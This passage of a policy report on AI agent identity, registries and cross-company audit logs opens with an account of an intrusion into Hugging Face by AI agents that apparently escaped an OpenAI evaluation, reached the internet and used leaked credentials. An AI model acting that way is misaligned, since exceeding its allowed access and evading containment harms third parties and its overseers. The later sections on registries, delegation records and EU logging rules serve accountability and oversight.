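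Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion carried out by an autonomous system. The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. At the time, it knew which credentials the attacker had touched but not which model was behind the attack. It reported the intrusion to the police.

OpenAI describes what happened next in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 17 July, it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, its own monitoring detected unusual activity around Artifactory, which at first seemed unrelated. The investigation led to an account at another company where the agents had been storing files, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of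 the credentials after the attack, and had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was the source when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The match came ten days after the agents first used the leaked credentials and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. This was fairly quick, but it depended on the source investigating itself and contacting the victim, which a criminal would not have done. OpenAI had also missed earlier opportunities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and the evaluation continued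 despite an alert in June.

Agent identifiers would probably have done little to help Hugging Face during the attack. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. A system that bound actions to account holders would have pointed investigators to those users. Once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, they could use the servers' credentials too. Reece's requirements explicitly do not cover an agent that bypasses its delegated permissions and uses other credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding agents' acts to a human through time-limited authorisations, but it also leaves stolen employee credentials out of scope. Nobody at OpenAI had delegated the attack, so there was also no delegation to record.

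Some related safeguards might have helped. Reece wants credentials to work only for someone who also controls a matching private key. If Hugging Face had required this, the leaked credentials alone would have been useless, although the agents might still have got in through the software flaws. The address of OpenAI's server was also a kind of identifier. If Hugging Face had noticed it early and had a directory linking it to a security contact at OpenAI, the two companies might have compared evidence days sooner. OpenAI's report does not establish when Hugging Face first noticed the address.

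After the source of the breach was found, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was still unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, and that questions about liability were expected. Hugging Face's chief executive had said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

### An owner in name only

In ordinary companies, the obstacle is often that nobody has decided who is responsible for an agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, write that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also write that businesses have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, although many of these are simple accounts and access keys that do not belong to an AI agent.

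A company can name someone as accountable for an agent's actions even if that person cannot review them all. Suppose a large recruitment firm makes one officer answerable for 20,000 agent decisions a day. Reviewing each for one minute would take 333 hours, the daily work of about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The officer's name could still appear in every delegation token, and every signature would be valid. An investigator could trace any decision to the officer within seconds, even though people had looked at almost none of them.

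One threat that Ramil and colleagues list is that owners may deny responsibility. Cryptographic binding makes such denials harder, but the officer's signature proves only that the officer authorised the agent. The officer may be blamed for decisions that nobody in that position could have checked. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that a series of individually authorised steps can produce an outcome that none of the authorisations anticipated, so reading a few permissions carefully at the start would not be enough to prevent it.

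The officer could review a random sample. At one decision a minute for eight hours, the officer could check 480 decisions, or 2.4% of the total. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, and the officer could recognise an error within that minute, the chance of missing all of them would be below 1%. Sampling is therefore good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If the agent made two terrible decisions a day, the officer would catch at least one of them about one day in 21. To notice biased patterns like those Bommasani and colleagues found, the officer would need to compare decisions as well as read them.

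Companies can also reserve human review for decisions above a threshold. If 100 of the 20,000 qualified, the officer would have almost five minutes for each. Reece wants the requirement for human approval to be attached to the delegated authority, so that no sub-agent can remove it. Each approval would cover one exact action and work only once, and a service that could not interpret the requirement would have to refuse the action. Approval thresholds suit large payments and data deletions, provided that aggregate limits stop an agent from splitting one large payment into many small ones. They suit hiring less well, because a rejection has almost no effect on the firm but may matter a great deal to the applicant. Reece also acknowledges that proof of approval does not show that the approver understood the action.

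Software could choose which cases the officer sees. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe "oversight layers" that detect when an agent needs outside intervention and let a person or another automated system step in. This would make full coverage practical, but it would also delegate part of the oversight to software.

Strict liability instead makes the firm pay for harm its agents cause, even if nobody was careless. The firm would then have a reason to prevent mistakes even if the officer did not read all 20,000 files, and it could decide how much to spend on reviewers, testing or slower agents. A nominal owner is enough for this purpose, as long as that owner is the firm and it can pay. Ramil and colleagues propose that owners commit collateral in advance, and an insurer could take on part of the risk.

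Strict liability works best when a victim knows about a loss and can prove what caused it. A job applicant rejected by agents at ten firms is rarely in that position. Without a claim, the firms pay nothing and have no financial reason to look more closely.

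## Registries of agents

The operator of a job board that receives a correctly signed request from hirebot4:7f3a may still not know whether the agent is in good standing or whom to contact if it misbehaves. A registry is a list where the operator can look this up. An entry usually has a status, such as current or revoked, and someone is responsible for keeping the entry accurate.

Proposed registries differ in what they list. One has an entry for every company that provides agents, another for every agent product, and others for individual agents or the people behind them. This choice largely determines what anyone can learn from a registry.

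### How an agent gets an entry

Agent Name Service, an open project under the Linux Foundation's LF Projects, builds on internet domain names. In the example on its website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, an agent's name is a version number followed by a domain, payments.example.com. A registration authority processes the registration, and a transparency log records it for outsiders to check. Another agent can then confirm that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that whoever is using the name holds the right key. The published specifications are still drafts.

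Someone else can buy a domain name after it expires, so an old log entry could end up pointing to the wrong company. Drake (2026) therefore proposes permanent identifiers in *Agent Identity Registry System*, an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. The proposal borrows the division of labour behind domain names. A governance authority sets the rules, a single operator keeps the master list, and competing companies called registrars deal with applicants.

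Suppose the retailer runs its hiring agent on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs. In Drake's strictest form of enrolment:

1. The registrar obtains the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's built-in key and checks that it is genuine.
2. The registrar sends a random value that only this chip can decrypt. The chip uses the value to authenticate its reply, which contains a new signing key made inside the chip.
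3. The registrar calculates a fingerprint of the built-in key and sends it to the operator, which refuses the application if the chip already belongs to another identity.
4. The operator creates the entry and assigns a permanent identifier made of twenty random consonants. Without vowels, no identifier can spell a word, so nobody has a reason to hoard attractive ones.

Each chip can only ever support one identity, so someone who wants a thousand identities at this level of assurance needs a thousand chips. An agent without such hardware can register at a lower level with an ordinary software key, and someone can get a thousand identities there just by generating a thousand keys. Drake admits that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for nonexistent chips, and that the master list could not detect this.

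Drake's entry records when the agent enrolled, which keys it has used, its registrar, and whether it has shut down. By design, it omits the operator's contact details and the agent's capabilities, both of which other services could record. A job applicant rejected by a hiring agent could therefore look up the agent's entry and still not know whom to complain to.

China's national agent-identity layer links each agent to an accountable person or company. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the bodies that run the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. A person proves their identity once, with a face check, through a service of the Ministry of Public Security. They install a connector on their own computer and register a public key for each agent. Companies prove their identity through the business register instead. A joint venture controlled by the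 State Information Center, a government body, keeps the links between agents and principals, while the national internet registry issues the agents' addresses. A service can confirm that an agent has a verified principal without learning who the principal is, because two agencies hold separate halves of that information.

One face check covers any number of agents, which makes the system convenient but also easier to abuse. A fraudster could pay someone to pass the check and then link a hundred agents to that person's name. An investigator would find a real, validly registered person who had little to do with the fraud. He et al. expect a market for such stand-ins to develop, as it has under other real-name systems.

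Hadfield and colleagues propose a similar link between agents and principals, but with a registry kept by a third party instead of the state. An agent would register, name its principal and receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which differs for each counterparty and can be traced to the principal only by the registry. The registry would also hold the "agent profile" mentioned earlier, which would cover the agent's goals, the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved it. The profile would also include a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's provider, its underlying models and the evaluations they have been through.

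A counterparty would check more of this when the risk is higher. A job board might let an agent read public advertisements without checking its identity, but confirm that the agent is registered before letting it download CVs, and ask for proof of authority before letting it pay for anything. Hadfield and colleagues think that companies could start this voluntarily, without a new law or government body.

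### Registration by law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk AI systems, though not agents as such, in an EU database. Recruitment software would generally qualify, since the Act lists employment as a high-risk area. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them shortly beforehand. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

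The European Commission had also wanted to narrow the database. It proposed that providers should no longer have to register a system in a listed area if they decide that the system is not high-risk. According to a legal briefing on the negotiations, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council both restored the duty. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that these providers now have to supply less information. Without the duty, a provider could leave the database on its own judgement, and a regulator looking for doubtful judgements would not know which providers to check.

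In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in July 2026 that would register companies instead of systems. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* explains that it covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. These platforms would have to offer interfaces for such agents, and a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use them. A provider could register on the basis of its own statements, which the FTC or an independent certifier would evaluate within 180 days, so an untruthful provider might operate for months before anyone examined its claims. The retailer's hiring agent would probably fall outside the draft because it acts for a company.

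CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes Estonia's June 2026 plan to give tracking numbers to individual agents, but only those with wide decision-making powers. The plan also includes a log of potentially harmful permissions, such as making payments or submitting documents. It is still incomplete.

Legal scholars have proposed registries that do more than list agents. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) compares registering an agent to creating a company and suggests three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a legal object with defined attributes and gives those behind it legal protections to encourage them to take part. Full registration also requires them to post a bond, which provides money if something goes wrong, and to accept a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach hopes that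 the resulting information would support an insurance market and that the system could then sustain itself without a government mandate.

Werbach draws on limited liability for the second tier's protections. Limited liability caps what a company's owners can lose, and Werbach would let courts set the protection aside in cases of abuse. These protections need care because a cap on the retailer's losses also limits what an injured person can recover, and the bond is introduced only in the third tier. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, focus more on the principal. They would register AI systems as legal objects linked to identified people or companies, with software checking the legal limits on an agent each time it acts.

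| Registry | What an entry stands for | Who runs it | Compulsory? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A version of an agent at a domain | Registration authorities | No | Draft specifications, working code |
| Drake | A long-lived agent | One operator with competing registrars | No | Individual IETF draft |
| Hadfield and colleagues | An agent tied to its principal | A third party | Not at first | Workshop proposal |
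| Werbach | An agent, in the upper tiers as a legal object | A decentralised blockchain | No | Academic proposal |
| Estonia | An agent with wide powers | Unsettled | Unsettled | Incomplete plan |
| Warner's draft | A provider of consumer agents | The FTC | For access to large platforms | Discussion draft |
| China's national layer | An agent linked to a verified principal | State bodies | No | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter |
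| EU database | A high-risk AI system | The European Commission | Yes | Main duties start in December 2027 |

China has at least two other schemes. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country's market regulator published national standards in June that include identity codes for agents. Organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to a Chinese news report, 华声在线's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened its own trial identity network to applicants, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* in the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). An agent registered in all three schemes would count three times unless someone matched the entries.

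Drake wants a single master list partly to make duplicate identities easier to prevent. If there were several lists, the same chip could obtain a new identity from each. A single list also makes everyone dependent on whoever runs it, so Drake proposes keeping encrypted copies from which another operator could take over.

### Counting agents and counting acts

Suppose that the recruitment-software company sells its hiring agent to 300 employers. In one month, each employer receives 300 applications, shortlists 30 people and rejects the other 270. The agent starts a separate sub-agent to check the references of each person on a shortlist. Different registries would give very different totals for the same month:

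| What the registry lists | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Providers | 1 |
| Agent products | 1 |
| Principals | 300 |
| Instances, leaving out sub-agents | 300 |
| Instances, including sub-agents | 9,300 |

All of these figures are correct, and each has a use. An official deciding which companies to inspect needs the list of providers. If the product has a fault, the list of principals shows which employers to warn. The EU database could show how many hiring systems are on the market and who makes them, but not whether a product has three customers or three thousand.

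None of the registries shows that the agents rejected 81,000 people, or who made those decisions. If recruiters read every application the agents marked for rejection in January, and all 300 employers dropped this step in February, the number of people rejected by software without human involvement would rise from 0 to 81,000, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

The count can also change without any change in delegation. If the company redesigns its product so that a new sub-agent grades each application, the last row grows by 90,000, to 99,300, but the agents still make the same decisions about the same people. A government that used the number of agents to measure delegation would record a tenfold increase in delegation when only the software design had changed.

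Counting acts would avoid some of these problems, but a registry doesn't record acts. Its entries change only when an agent registers, changes hands or shuts down. Acts happen between these events, on the systems of the deployer and the service provider, and someone has to record them there.

A registry could still help measure delegation if its entries included permissions. With Hadfield and colleagues' profile or Estonia's permission log, an official could count how many agents may reject applicants without asking a person. In the example, this number would rise from 0 to 300 in February if the employers updated their entries. The count would measure how much authority people have given to agents, but not how often agents use it. Employers might also grant broad permissions just in case, much as people accept every permission a phone app requests, and the count would then overstate how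 much they delegate.

Pairwise identifiers would make agents harder to count. Two job boards that compared their lists could not tell whether they had dealt with one hiring agent or two, so only the registry could remove the duplicates. In China's system, the State Information Center could group agents by principal without knowing the principals' names. This would let it count each principal's agents, but also build a profile of each principal.

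Every such count leaves out unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now use agents without official approval, often without their directors' knowledge. An employee who quietly sets up an agent to sort CVs is unlikely to enter it in a public list. China's system is also voluntary under present law, so its total would cover only the agents whose principals chose to link them.

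### Short-lived agents and stale entries

Some agents last only as long as a single task, so a reference-checking sub-agent might finish before its registry entry was ready. If each sub-agent got a permanent entry of the kind Drake proposes, a company that started a million a day would add 365 million entries in a year, nearly all for agents that no longer existed. There are enough possible identifiers for this (about 3.8 × 10²⁵), but Drake wants limits on enrolment to stop anyone from filling up the registry. The draft also defines its subject as an independently accountable actor, which excludes many running copies of a program.

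The practical solution is to register the long-lived agent and let its sub-agents rely on that entry. China's system allows this, since sub-agents that share their parent's connector also share its key and need no registration of their own. The parent and all its sub-agents then produce identical signatures, so an investigator can trace an act to the group but not to the sub-agent that performed it. This may be enough to find the responsible person, but it does not help count sub-agents, and it would make it harder to find out which of them had obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a CV.

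A registry can also go on listing agents that have stopped running. In Drake's design, an agent's status changes to decommissioned only if someone signs the request with one of its active keys. If the retailer throws away the computer that holds the only key, the registry will list the agent as operational permanently. This rule stops an attacker from taking over an identity by claiming to have lost the device, but the gap between the number of agents listed as operational and the number running would grow every year.

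A registry could remove entries that owners do not renew by an expiry date, but a useful agent might then lose access because someone missed a reminder. The registry could instead keep the permanent identifier and record when the owner last confirmed that the agent was running. Investigators could still look up old agents, and anyone counting agents could leave out entries not confirmed for, say, three months.

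A registry can also list an entry as current when its details are wrong. The retailer may have replaced the manager named as responsible, or given the agent wider permissions than its profile lists. A registry operator can check automatically that a key still works, but it would have to ask the retailer whether a person still supervises the agent.

### Who can refuse or revoke an entry

If an agent starts to cause harm, a registry that can revoke its entry could warn every service at once. In China's system, services check an agent's credential at each call that requires one, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next such call. But the agent keeps running and can still use services that do not require a credential.

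The same power could shut out a law-abiding person. He et al. call this power a pseudonymous kill switch over all of a principal's agents. Under the rules, the State Information Center may use it only after a formal request from an authorised government agency, but nothing technical stops the center from acting without one. The rules do not yet specify which agencies may make requests, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how a blocked person can appeal.

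Drake, at the other extreme, gives nobody the power to delete or revoke an agent's identity. The governance authority can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, which stops it from issuing credentials, but the registrar's agents can move to another registrar and keep their identifiers. Services can still refuse any agent they distrust. This design protects agents' owners from a hostile registry, but each service has to learn about a dangerous agent for itself or rely on someone else's blocklist. During an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the time this takes could allow more damage.

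Warner's draft divides the power to exclude providers between the FTC and the platforms. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties. A platform could refuse a provider that had not registered, that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or whose agents kept acting after a user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse agents under its own security standards, but it would have to publish those standards and explain each refusal to the provider and the FTC. The provider could fix the problem or appeal, and the FTC could order the platform to grant access if the refusal was arbitrary. These safeguards are useful because many large platforms offer their own agents and might be tempted to treat a competitor as a security risk.

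A registry's effect depends on how many services require registration. He and colleagues point out that the pressure to join a voluntary system grows as more services require its credentials. If every large job board in a country required them, an employer whose agents lost their entries would have to go back to searching by hand, even though no law required registration.

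## Activity records that cross company boundaries

A registry entry can show that the retailer's hiring agent exists and what it may do, but finding out what it did requires records of its activity. In January 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues outlined how deployers and service providers could keep activity logs, which store some of an agent's inputs and outputs. The logs could also record changes to the agent, such as updates to its weights (the numbers set during training).

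### What each company can log

Suppose the hiring agent fetches 400 CVs from the job board and marks 370 for rejection. The recruitment-software company could log everything from the retailer's instructions to the 370 decisions, but the job board could log only the search and the CVs it sent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues expect a deployer's log to be better for understanding how a tool affects an agent's behaviour, and a service provider's log to be better for understanding the tool's own effects. For example, the job board might discover that hiring agents from every vendor fetch the first 400 results and ignore the rest, which would be hard to see in one retailer's files.

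Service providers have reason to keep logs because they can use them to improve an interface or stop abuse. Deployers are under more pressure not to keep them, because many business customers don't want a supplier to store their confidential material. When Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote, deployers of language models were already offering these customers contracts without logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Under a contract like Google's, a deployer can run automatic filters while the agent works and stop it if the filters detect abuse, but has no logs to search after three days. Filters also catch only what their designers can recognise at the time. A biased pattern of rejections builds up over months, so finding it requires stored records.

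The deployer also has to decide how much detail to record. For the 400 applications, it could write a one-line summary with the vacancy and the number of rejections, or keep a full account of 20 randomly chosen applications or of all 400. The summary would not help a rejected applicant who complains, and the sample would have only a one-in-20 chance of including their file. The full log would include it, but would also put 400 people's work histories into another database, and someone would have to pay to store and analyse it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest matching the detail to the risk, and think a regulator might require a complete record where an agent works in a high-risk setting.

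### Records that outlive the agent

An instance that sorts CVs for a retailer in March may finish in an afternoon. If it tends to pick people who leave within a year, the retailer can't discover this until the following spring, long after the instance has ended. Someone would then need to compare the staff records with the log from March. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore argue that companies may have to keep logs well beyond an agent's lifetime.

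A user can also replace an agent with another that continues its work. Suppose the retailer shuts down its instance at the end of each month and starts a new one with the same prompt and memory. Each log would show a month of ordinary hiring, and only someone who combined the twelve logs could see that the same criteria had applied all year. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest logging how long an agent has run and whether it uses external memory, and combining the logs when one agent continues another's work. That works only if the logs identify the memory each new instance loaded.

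Joining logs is harder when they belong to different companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace how a malfunction spreads through a network of agents, but they don't specify a format that would let investigators match one company's entries with another's.

### Giving separate records a common thread

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft last revised in September, tries to connect logged events to the requests and approvals behind them. Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. They object that ordinary logs capture isolated events. A log might contain "payment executed" without showing who wanted the payment, who approved it or which agents handled the request.

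In their design, the user, every agent and every outside service each record their own part of a task. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe these kinds of record:

- An interaction record captures what a person and an agent said to each other, including approvals and refusals. It can also capture a conversation between agents.
- An action record captures something an agent did in another system, such as adding an event to a calendar.
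- A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, what it covers and any conditions on its use.
- An authorisation-transition record captures a change in what an agent may do, for example when a person approves a purchase or a permission expires.
- A service record comes from the website or tool on the receiving end, and reflects the request as it arrived there, whatever the agent reports.

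Authorisation-transition records matter most for agents that run for a long time. A purchasing agent might work for weeks while its permissions change, and an auditor could replay the changes to work out what it was allowed to do at a given time. Service records are the least developed part of the design. Kühlewind and Birkholz include them in the overview but have not yet given them a separate format.

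To connect the records, every request carries an "audit context", a set of labels sent in web request headers or inside an access token. A trace identifier stays the same throughout the task, and a parent identifier points to the event that directly led to the current one. Other labels identify the acting agent, the person it acts for and the chain of delegation so far. Each company copies the labels into its own records.

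Kühlewind and Birkholz give sample records in which, at ten o'clock, an agent adds an event to a user's calendar and, a minute later, lets a sub-agent send emails until half past ten. Both records have the trace identifier "trace-abc". The calendar record lists the user's earlier instruction as its parent, and the delegation record lists the calendar action. Anyone who later obtains the records can use these labels to put them in order, so no central system has to monitor the actions as they happen. The records are for finding out afterwards how an agent used a permission that a service can check in advance with a delegation token.

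### A cheap flight that became a business-class ticket

Flanagan thinks perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is to settle liability, and asks who would be responsible if an agent booked a trip that exceeded its user's budget. In a similar example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

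Kühlewind and Birkholz don't work out the records for this case. With invented details, they might look like this, all under one trace identifier:

| Who leaves the record | Type | Contents | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Interaction | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday. I may have to cancel." | None |
| Traveller | Authorisation transition | The traveller's agent may now buy one ticket for up to £800 | Traveller's request |
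| Traveller's agent | Delegation | The agency's agent may buy one ticket for up to £800: economy, cancellable, lowest price | Traveller's request |
| Agency's agent | Delegation | The airline's agent may issue one ticket for up to £800: any cabin, earliest departure | Delegation by the traveller's agent |
| Airline's agent | Action | Orders a business-class, non-cancellable ticket for £640 | Delegation by the agency's agent |
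| Airline's reservation system | Service | Receives that order and issues the ticket | Order by the airline's agent |

An auditor who checked only permissions would find nothing wrong, because £640 is below the limit at every step. The auditor also has to look at what the traveller wanted. To do this, the auditor follows the parent identifiers from the ticket back to the original request and compares the instructions each agent received with what it did next.

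The traveller's agent interpreted the original request sensibly and asked the agency's agent for the cheapest cancellable economy ticket. The agency's agent dropped those conditions and asked the airline's agent for the earliest seat in any cabin, so the airline's agent was within its instructions when it chose a business-class seat. The traveller should therefore ask the agency for a refund. If the agency's agent had passed the conditions on correctly, the same comparison of requests would have shown that the airline was at fault. If the traveller's agent had left them out, the agency would have done what it was asked to do.

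The auditor can find the fault only because the delegation records include the conditions. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample delegation record contains only a permission to send email and an expiry time. If the agents in the flight example had recorded only "may buy one ticket, until 6 p.m.", neither handover would show a fault. The auditor would then need the conversation between the agents, which the agency might have stored separately or not at all.

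Some cases would remain unclear even with complete records. If economy had sold out, the business-class seat might have been the cheapest one left, and the mistake would be that no agent checked with the traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the records to include actions that an agent should have referred to a person but did not. However, an agent that does not realise it should ask will probably not record the omission. The auditor could see that there was no approval, but would still have to judge whether one was necessary.

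### Why an agent's own record proves little

Suppose the agency denies the mistake and produces a record in which its agent asked for a cancellable economy ticket. The agency controls both the agent and the log, so it could have changed the entry after the traveller complained. An honest agency's log could also be wrong, for example if a language model summarised its own actions inaccurately. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of itself is useful to the company running it, but they don't think it can settle a dispute with an outsider. They want an independent auditing service to collect and sign the records.

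The airline's copy of the request is probably the best evidence. If the agency's agent signed the full contents, the airline can show the signed request, and the agency would have to argue that someone stole its key. Without such a signature, the auditor has two incompatible records, and the labels that connect them don't help the auditor decide which is correct.

Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two optional ways to strengthen a record. One is attestation, which provides evidence about the system that produced the record. In the strongest version, the computer produces evidence of its software and configuration, and a separate verifier compares this with the expected values. This could show that the agency's record came from the normal recording software, not an altered version. A weaker version is the agency's own signature.

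The other is a transparency log, a public or semi-public list that its operator can add entries to but nobody can quietly remove them from. In a toy version, the operator starts from 0 and, for each new entry, multiplies the previous result by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. If the entries are 17, 42 and 8, the results are 17, 61 and 35. Anyone can save the final 35. If someone later changes the first entry to 18, the final result becomes 84, which no longer matches the saved one. With only two digits, a cheat could easily adjust the other entries to get back to 35, but real logs use hashes, which make this impractical. They usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so a receipt proving that an entry is in a log of a million needs only about 20 hashes.

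The agency could register a hash of its record, keeping the contents out of the log, and receive a dated receipt. If it did this when it booked the flight, the traveller would know that nobody had rewritten the record since the complaint. If the receipt were dated three weeks after the booking, the auditor would have good reason for suspicion. A dishonest log operator might still show different versions of the log to different people, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records in several logs and checking that they agree.

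Attestation and transparency logs make it harder to change an account of events later, but they don't establish that the account is true. If the proper software records a false statement, attestation can still confirm that the proper software was running, and a transparency log can preserve the statement indefinitely. The auditor therefore still needs a second account of what happened.

Companies could also do without an outside store. In a variant that Kühlewind and Birkholz describe, each agent's operator runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other party's store over their existing connection. The agency and the airline would then both hold a copy of the agency's request, so neither could change its own copy unnoticed. This would be cheaper to set up but would offer little protection if the two companies agreed to change both copies.

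### Where the trail breaks

The design depends on every company passing on the audit context. Suppose the agency's agent connects to the airline through an old system that drops unfamiliar headers. The airline would start a new trace, and the auditor would have two sets of records with nothing to join them. If the context survives each handover nine times out of ten, it survives five handovers 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

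An engineer named Sweeney raised a version of this problem on an IETF mailing list in May 2026, asking for guidance on chains where a step uses browser cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens instead of OAuth. These are common ways to log in, so a standard that works only between modern systems would often fail when a chain reaches an older one.

An investigation can sometimes succeed even when the chain is broken. The traveller's agent recorded that it handed the task to the agency, so the auditor knows to ask the agency next, and the ticket number would lead to the airline's records. A rejected job applicant rarely has anything like a ticket number. If the hiring agent passed the application to a screening service and the context was lost, the applicant might never learn that the service existed.

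Companies may also withhold records deliberately. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't handle a hostile service that refuses to record what it did, or operators who all collude. They want systems to note when evidence is unavailable, since its absence may matter to an auditor. This helps if an honest participant notices the gap, but does little if the agency and the airline have both decided to keep no records.

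Even when every record exists, perhaps no one has the right to collect them all. The traveller has the original request, and the two companies have the rest. Kühlewind and Birkholz define the role of auditor and propose an interface for searching the records, but a technical standard can't force an airline to answer a stranger's query. The traveller would need a contract that promises access, a cooperative company or a court order. The companies must also have kept the records. If the agency deletes its records after 30 days and the flight is two months away, they will be gone by the time a traveller who first checks the ticket on the day of the flight asks for them.

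Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that the setting affects who can impose controls. A company that runs all the agents in a system can impose controls on all of them. When several companies share a platform under agreed rules, no single company can do this, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The flight example could belong to either of the last two settings. A travel marketplace's rules could require members to keep records and could name an auditor. If the agents found one another on the open web, the traveller would be relying on whatever records each company had chosen to keep.

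The design is also meant for tracing particular events, not for measuring delegation. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe it as "inherently post-hoc", meaning that it is used after an interaction ends to establish what happened, and they leave real-time uses out of scope. The proposed interface would allow searches by agent, tool or period, but the design doesn't include a running total of, say, how many tickets agents buy without asking anyone. Someone would have to calculate that from many companies' records, which raises other problems.

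### Progress towards a standard

The draft is an individual submission to the IETF with no official standing, and it will expire in March 2027 unless renewed. It lists many parts as possible future work, including the exact record formats, the headers that would carry the audit context and guidance on how long to keep records.

In May 2026, the draft's supporters tried to start a working group that could complete the work. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session, where IETF participants discuss whether to take up a new topic. The other supporters were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, and they expected about 100 people to attend. Much of the proposal would reuse existing standards for permissions, attestation and transparency logs. The main new piece would be a common data model for the records.

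The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Its history of the request (2026) gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the objection was to the idea, the overlap with existing groups or the state of the preparations.

The IETF held the session on this topic four months later, at its San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. Speakers were to present the needs of ordinary users, of companies that set up cloud services, and of people who want to audit audio and text. The rules barred presentations of draft solutions. The session was due to close with questions to help the IETF decide what to do next. The IETF does not appear to have published a decision by early December on whether to form a working group.

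If it approves one, the group will still need to agree on the formats, and companies will then have to build them into their products. Until then, two companies that want to join their records have to agree on their own labels.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The law may require companies to keep some logs before a common format exists. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and must support monitoring while it is in use. For most systems, the Act does not specify exactly what the logs must contain, but systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified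 the result.

The Act divides the duty to keep these logs between the "provider" and the "deployer". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, here the recruitment-software company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the retailer. Researchers who write about agents usually use "deployer" to mean the company that runs the software. Under the Act, the provider and deployer must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. A national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives its reasons.

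The Digital Omnibus delays these duties for hiring software until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A vendor that launches a hiring agent before that date could therefore avoid the logging rules, but agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

The duties also cover only part of the trail. The job board doesn't have to keep a log under these articles just because a hiring agent visited it. The Act doesn't require the retailer and the software company to use a common trace identifier. A flight-booking agent generally wouldn't count as high-risk, so none of the records in the traveller's case would be compulsory under these rules.

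A six-month minimum is also short for the delayed effects that worried Chan, Ezell and colleagues. If the retailer's agent screened applicants in March, both companies could delete the logs in September. The retailer would not know whether the people its agent chose had stayed for a year until the following spring, about six months after the logs were deleted.

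## Whether the records can be added up

Even if every company kept its logs for years and let an official read them, the official would still have to work out cumulative delegation, the sum of many separate decisions to let agents act, each of which may be reasonable alone. Counting log entries does not measure this, because rejecting a job applicant and setting a calendar reminder may each take up one line.

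### What a total needs

The official first has to choose a class of decisions, such as rejections of job applications. For one month in one city, the figures might look like this (all of them are invented):

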